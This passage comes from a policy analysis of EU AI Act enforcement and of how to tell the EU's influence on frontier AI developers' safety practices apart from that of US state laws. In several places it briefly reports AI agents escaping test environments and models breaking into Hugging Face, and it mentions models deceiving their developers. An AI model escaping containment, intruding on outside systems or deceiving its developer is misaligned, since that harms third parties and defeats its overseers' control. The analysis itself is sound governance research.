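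All three figures are far below the 100 people that the people who wrote the Code's safety chapter wanted. They expected the chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies, so a team of 38 would have two to eight people per company. That may be enough to read reports and ask follow-up questions, but so few people would struggle to run full evaluations of several companies' models at once, particularly if developers release new models every few months.

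The Commission wants 38 extra posts, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In the meantime, the AI Office can get help from ENISA and appoint members of the Scientific Panel to carry out evaluations.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations urged EU leaders to go beyond requests and, if necessary, fine developers and remove models from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also asked the EU to independently check developers' claims about computing power and test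 results, since the strictest duties currently rely on companies' own reports.

The United States may also discourage the Commission from imposing large fines. Soares reports that President Trump responded to Google's €890 million fine by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatening it with serious consequences.

### What an order would change outside the EU

The Commission's powers concern the EU market and risks to the EU, but some measures it could order would affect people everywhere. Whether a measure has effects outside the EU depends more on what the developer has to change than on how severe the penalty is.

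| What the Commission might order | Likely effect outside the EU |
|---|---|
| A fuller report or missing technical documentation | None, unless preparing it reveals a problem |
| A missing training-content summary | Anyone can read it, but the model stays the same |
| A filter or extra monitoring in a chatbot | Limited, because the developer can apply it only to EU accounts |
| New training to make a model safer | Reaches all users if the developer sells one version |
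| Better security for a model's weights | Protects people everywhere |
| Safer test environments | Protects people everywhere |
| Withdrawal from the EU market | None directly, since others can keep using the model |

An order to retrain a model might not change what users outside Europe get. The developer would still have the old weights, so it could keep selling the earlier version there without paying for more training. It might accept the cost of running both versions if the safer, retrained model refused many harmless requests or performed noticeably worse. If customers could hardly tell the difference, it would probably use the new version everywhere.

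Changes to testing are much harder to limit to Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic test their models before they know which country a given request will come from, and an agent that escapes onto the internet can reach a server in Graz as easily as one in New York. If the Commission made a developer contain its agents better during tests, that would protect potential victims in every country. But the Commission's legal authority is most uncertain here, because a court might decide that the research exclusion covers such tests.

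Binding commitments could get around this problem. To avoid a long investigation, a developer might promise to contain its agents more securely, and the Commission could accept the promise without a court deciding whether the Act covers testing. The formal procedure is for systemic risks at Union level, so the company could still try to limit its promise to models it sells in Europe, but for the leading developers that would include most of their main models.

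The requests may already have had some effect. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their safety practices since the incidents. A company with no good answer would have a reason to improve before replying, and a change to its laboratory would apply to every model it tests there. But both companies also had strong reasons of their own to prevent another break-in, and their replies are not public.

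Withdrawal would have almost the opposite effect from the one Bradford describes, because Europeans would lose the model while everyone else kept using it unchanged. The threat of withdrawal could still change the model worldwide if the developer fixed it to keep its European customers. That is more likely for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which earns most of its money from its models, than for one that gives its models away.

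## Separating the EU's influence from other pressures

A developer that improved its safety practices after August 2025 may have had reasons unrelated to the EU. California's law on frontier AI took effect five months after the EU duties began, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws. Developers may also have been responding to AI agents' escapes from test environments and to the models' growing capabilities. Most of the changes in developers' practices are consistent with more than one of these causes. The EU's influence is easiest to identify where its rules require something that the American laws don't, such as a training-content summary in the Commission's format or attention to harmful manipulation.

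### Other reasons for developers to change

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the strongest rival explanation for developers' practices. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, eight weeks after the EU duties began. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and internal governance. They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

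New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027, but developers have until 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor. According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

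Laws can influence companies before taking effect. Morrison Foerster advises developers to start preparing for RAISE early, so a change a developer makes in late 2026 could be a response to a law that doesn't apply until 2027.

The US federal government mostly opposes state AI laws, but it has voluntary agreements with developers to test their models before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements give all five companies a reason to let outsiders evaluate their models.

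Incidents and growing capability gave OpenAI more immediate reasons to act in the summer of 2026 than EU rules did. Its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and early evidence then suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest cybersecurity threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until stronger security was in place.

Customers and investors also put pressure on developers, but there is less evidence about them. Companies that buy AI models often want documentation, which may be why IBM and WRITER publish more than most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, suggests that OpenAI's support for stricter rules could also reassure investors after the Hugging Face break-in. Neither explanation accounts for a document's format or publication date,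 so both are hard to test.

### What the EU and the three states require

The table is based on METR's comparison, last updated in July 2026, and the texts of the state laws. The last column marks the differences that could help separate the EU's influence from that of American law.

| Subject | EU Act and Code | SB 53 (California) | RAISE (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
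| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations, or designated | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | The EU covers smaller models |
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office; public summary only where needed | Public, with redactions | Public and "in detail" | Public from 2028 | Full publication is an American duty |
| Report on each new model | Sent to the AI Office before EU release | Public by release | Public by release | Public and machine-readable | The EU report is private by default |
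| Risks | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | CBRN weapons, loss of control, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Only the EU covers manipulation |
| Outside evaluation or audit | Independent evaluators for new models, with exceptions | Optional; the developer must disclose how far it used them | Same as SB 53 | Yearly audit of procedures from 2028 | Only the EU requires outsiders to test models |
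| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | The EU covers more kinds of incident |

All three states also require developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Illinois's auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework but, unlike the outside evaluator in the EU Code, doesn't have to test whether the model is safe. After 2028, an audit report on a developer's website will therefore be evidence of Illinois's influence, but an outside test of a model's dangerous capabilities will not.

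CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals: six state bills, the EU Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found a common baseline of four measures for developers: writing a safety framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing their models' risks and reducing them. The overlap is weakest on publication, which the Code only partly requires.

A developer that follows the baseline could be responding to any of these rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a 95% chance of publishing a full safety framework whether or not the EU Code exists, because California requires one. Finding the framework on its website would then not be evidence either way about the Code's influence. But if the company has a 60% chance of testing for manipulation under the Code and a 10% chance without it, finding such a test multiplies the odds that the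 Code made a difference by six. Five kinds of evidence can help separate the causes in this way, though each can mislead.

### Timing

The timing of developers' changes rules out some explanations. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework a week before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, which doesn't cover that risk. The leading developers began to publish training-content summaries only in 2026, as the Commission's power to impose fines approached.

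The dates of the training-data summaries alone can't show whether EU or California law prompted the work, because another California law required developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data by 1 January 2026. A company that had already gathered this information for California would have found it easier to write the EU summary.

Dates alone can be misleading evidence of the EU's influence. On 18 August 2026, sixteen days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI announced stronger security and monitoring for models in development. Informal pressure from the AI Office may have contributed, but the Hugging Face incident explains the timing better. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the growing risks to that incident and the evidence about Astra, and the AI Office did not send its first formal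 requests until six days after the announcement.

Delays between a rule and a developer's response make the EU's influence hard to isolate. A company may need a year to build a team that can protect its models from insiders, so a measure it introduces in late 2026 could be a response to the Code of July 2025. But California's law, the new American bills and the summer's incidents would also be plausible causes.

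### Signatories and other developers

If the EU Code changed what companies do, signatories should behave differently from companies that refused to sign. OpenAI, which signed, and Meta, which refused, are useful to compare because both are large American companies. If Meta has trained a model above the compute threshold in California's SB 53, that law applies to both companies, so comparing them would remove most of California's influence.

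So far, the comparison shows little effect from signing. Meta has published training-content summaries much like those of the signatories, and the signatories' small lead in the documentation studies came mostly from what they tell customers. In December 2025, Meta's framework didn't cover manipulation, but neither did those of xAI, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which had signed the safety chapter.

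This doesn't mean that EU law had little effect, because the Act binds Meta too.

Meta's framework could still provide a better test of the EU's influence, because it left out both manipulation and loss of control. California law now gives the company a reason to add loss of control, but only EU law gives it a legal reason to add manipulation. If Meta added only loss of control, American law would be the more likely cause.

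Chinese developers are a less useful comparison because they are largely outside the practical reach of both the EU and California. Comparing American developers with them can't show which of the two had more influence on the American developers.

### Requirements that only the EU imposes

The best available evidence of the EU's influence is content that only EU rules call for. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each added coverage of harmful manipulation to a public framework since August 2025, and no American state requires this. The training-content summaries are even stronger evidence, because a developer would have no other reason to fill in the Commission's template.

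Some apparent signs of EU influence in Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework could also reflect California's SB 53. The framework has a new section on governance, and SB 53 requires developers to describe their internal governance. Google promises to review the framework at least once a year, which is also the minimum under SB 53. The framework also adds protection against insiders, and SB 53 requires developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties".

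California's SB 53 doesn't specify how strong a developer's security must be, whereas the Code sets a minimum and names the same two groups of attackers as Google's framework. The Code is still the better explanation for the level of protection Google recommends, but SB 53 alone could explain why Google wrote about insiders and governance at all.

Outside evaluation is also weaker evidence than the table suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI used outside testers before the EU duties began, and agreements with CAISI now cover the five largest American developers that signed the safety chapter, apart from Amazon. We would need more specific evidence to identify the Code's influence, such as evaluators regularly getting the 20 business days of access that the Code recommends.

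The Hugging Face break-in shows more clearly how the two legal systems differ. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident: two involve death or injury, one involves harm from a catastrophic risk, and one involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The break-in fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The EU Code, by contrast, counts a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is hurt.

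OpenAI probably notified the EU of the incident because of EU law, but this filing to a regulator changed nothing for people elsewhere. OpenAI also told the public about the incident. No American rule required it to do so, and it may have done so because Hugging Face already knew.

Models that fall between the EU's and California's computing thresholds offer another test of the EU's influence. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, while SB 53 could apply only to those above 10^26. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked about fifteen models between the two thresholds and three above the higher one, according to CSIS. If a developer publishes a risk assessment of a model in the lower group, California's duty to report on new frontier models can't be the reason. The assessment would support the EU explanation only if the developer,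 unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, hadn't published similar ones before August 2025.

The presence or absence of EU-specific content in a company's public documents can be a misleading sign of the EU's influence. Google might have added manipulation as a risk without the Code, and another company may have adopted all of the Code's requirements in documents that only the AI Office sees. Finding EU-specific content is therefore more informative than failing to find it.

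### The reasons developers give

Developers usually name more than one law when they explain their compliance documents. Anthropic introduced its compliance framework as a response to "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements" and later listed the EU Code alongside SB 53, the California law. OpenAI also cites both in explaining its Frontier Governance Framework. These statements show that the companies wanted one document to satisfy several regulators, but they don't show which regulator made them write it.

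OpenAI attributed its August 2026 security changes to the Hugging Face breach and Astra's capabilities, and cited no law. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's explanation is more believable because the company accepted substantial training delays and extra computing to act on it.

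Even so, these explanations serve OpenAI's interests. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit, cited by The Next Web, pointed out that the company can advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the stricter rules OpenAI wants in California could protect it from smaller competitors, though he added that they might be necessary anyway.

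OpenAI has also described the EU Code differently depending on what it wanted. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom on 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked California to treat companies that signed the Code as complying with state law (Lehane, 2025). Lehane argued that the Code already imposed requirements similar to many that California was considering. OpenAI wanted to avoid a second set of rules, so it had a reason to stress how much the Code covered. A year later, it asked California for stricter rules than those in SB 53.

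Developers may also understate the EU's influence, because crediting the EU with a safety improvement could harm them politically in Washington. Google DeepMind's silence about the Code is therefore weak evidence that the Code had no effect.

### Practices that continue without a legal duty

If a developer keeps up a practice where no law requires it, the law probably isn't the main reason for it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks well before August 2025. Anthropic still keeps its voluntary policy alongside the framework it wrote for regulators, and says that much of the regulatory framework reflects practices it has followed for years. It would probably keep a framework of some kind even if California and the EU both repealed their laws.

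Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 is a more recent example. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled the restriction, and that another company might have decided differently. The Commission didn't yet have its enforcement powers, and SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they manage risks but doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's concern about the model's hacking ability therefore explains the restriction better than any law does.

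OpenAI and Anthropic cover harmful manipulation in the documents they use to meet legal requirements but not in their voluntary frameworks, which suggests that they made this commitment because of the EU Code. Google DeepMind's commitment is in its main framework and might last longer.

Few cases let researchers separate the effect of the EU's rules from that of California's, because the leading developers sell their main models in both places. Researchers could look at models that a company offers only outside the EU, but developers withheld very few from the EU in 2026. They could also study models that companies use only internally, but California requires reports on those too, and the EU's rules may cover some of them.

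A practice that began because of EU rules may also continue without them because the developer has already done the setup work. Anthropic spent time building simulated social media platforms to measure manipulation, and running the same test on another model now takes much less work. If the EU dropped manipulation from the Code and Anthropic continued testing, we couldn't conclude that it would have built the test without the Code.

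### Whether the EU shaped the American laws

The EU might also have influenced developers indirectly. If European rules inspired SB 53, and SB 53 led a company to publish its safety framework, the EU would deserve some of the credit.

There is some direct evidence for this. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote shortly before the final votes, says the bill "draws inspiration from" the EU AI Act, an expert report that Newsom had commissioned, and SB 1047, a stricter California bill that he vetoed in 2024. The expert report discussed the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations and the Commission's power to consider other criteria.

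The committee made this remark in a passage about which companies the bill should cover, and California didn't follow the EU on that question. It set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's, added a revenue limit, and gave no official the Commission's power to designate smaller models. The committee named the Act as a source but not the Code, which contains most of the detail about safety frameworks.

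The dates also make it unlikely that the American approach came from the Code. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to write safety protocols and hire outside auditors. The Code's drafters first met that same month. New York's legislature passed the original version of RAISE in June 2025, a month before the final Code appeared. According to CSIS, the threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

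American lawmakers mostly gave domestic reasons for their laws. The California Legislature wrote that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies this passage almost exactly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Newsom called California's law a blueprint for other states, particularly while there was no comprehensive federal framework. The Daily Herald reported that Governor Pritzker, when signing the Illinois law, criticised Congress and the president for not passing something similar.

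California also rejected the most direct route for EU influence, which was Lehane's proposal to let companies meet their duties there by signing the EU Code. European rules would then have governed those companies' safety practices in both places. All three states let equivalent federal rules replace at least some of their own, but none does this for EU rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, would have accepted a developer's agreement to follow EU safety requirements, but the state enacted a separate bill, SB 315, which has no such provision.

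CSIS concludes that the similarities probably don't come from a Brussels effect. It describes a "coevolution" in which many of the same people and companies worked on the rules in several places at once. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the group that wrote the EU Code's measures on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned. Laura Caroli, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, now advises a political group in the European Parliament, so she had no obvious reason to play down Europe's role.

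Shared experts make it difficult to say where an idea began. Bommasani could have carried ideas from Brussels to Sacramento or the other way round, or the ideas in both places could have come from the companies' own frameworks. Changes during negotiations may also hide a law's origins. Lawmakers added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, the month the final Code appeared. The Code might have encouraged them to add it, but they later removed it, so developers do not have to follow it.

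Even if the EU inspired parts of California's SB 53, the duty to publish a full safety framework would still be California's own, and the EU's rules on manipulation have no counterpart in the American laws. The EU's indirect influence is therefore most plausible for the requirements that the EU and American laws share, but companies' earlier practices are also a good explanation for those.

The causes may become harder to separate after 2026. OpenAI has asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, a stage that the EU's rules already partly cover. If California agrees, better monitoring at that stage could be a response to either government's rules. The Illinois audits could have a similar effect if auditors begin to test models as well as check procedures.
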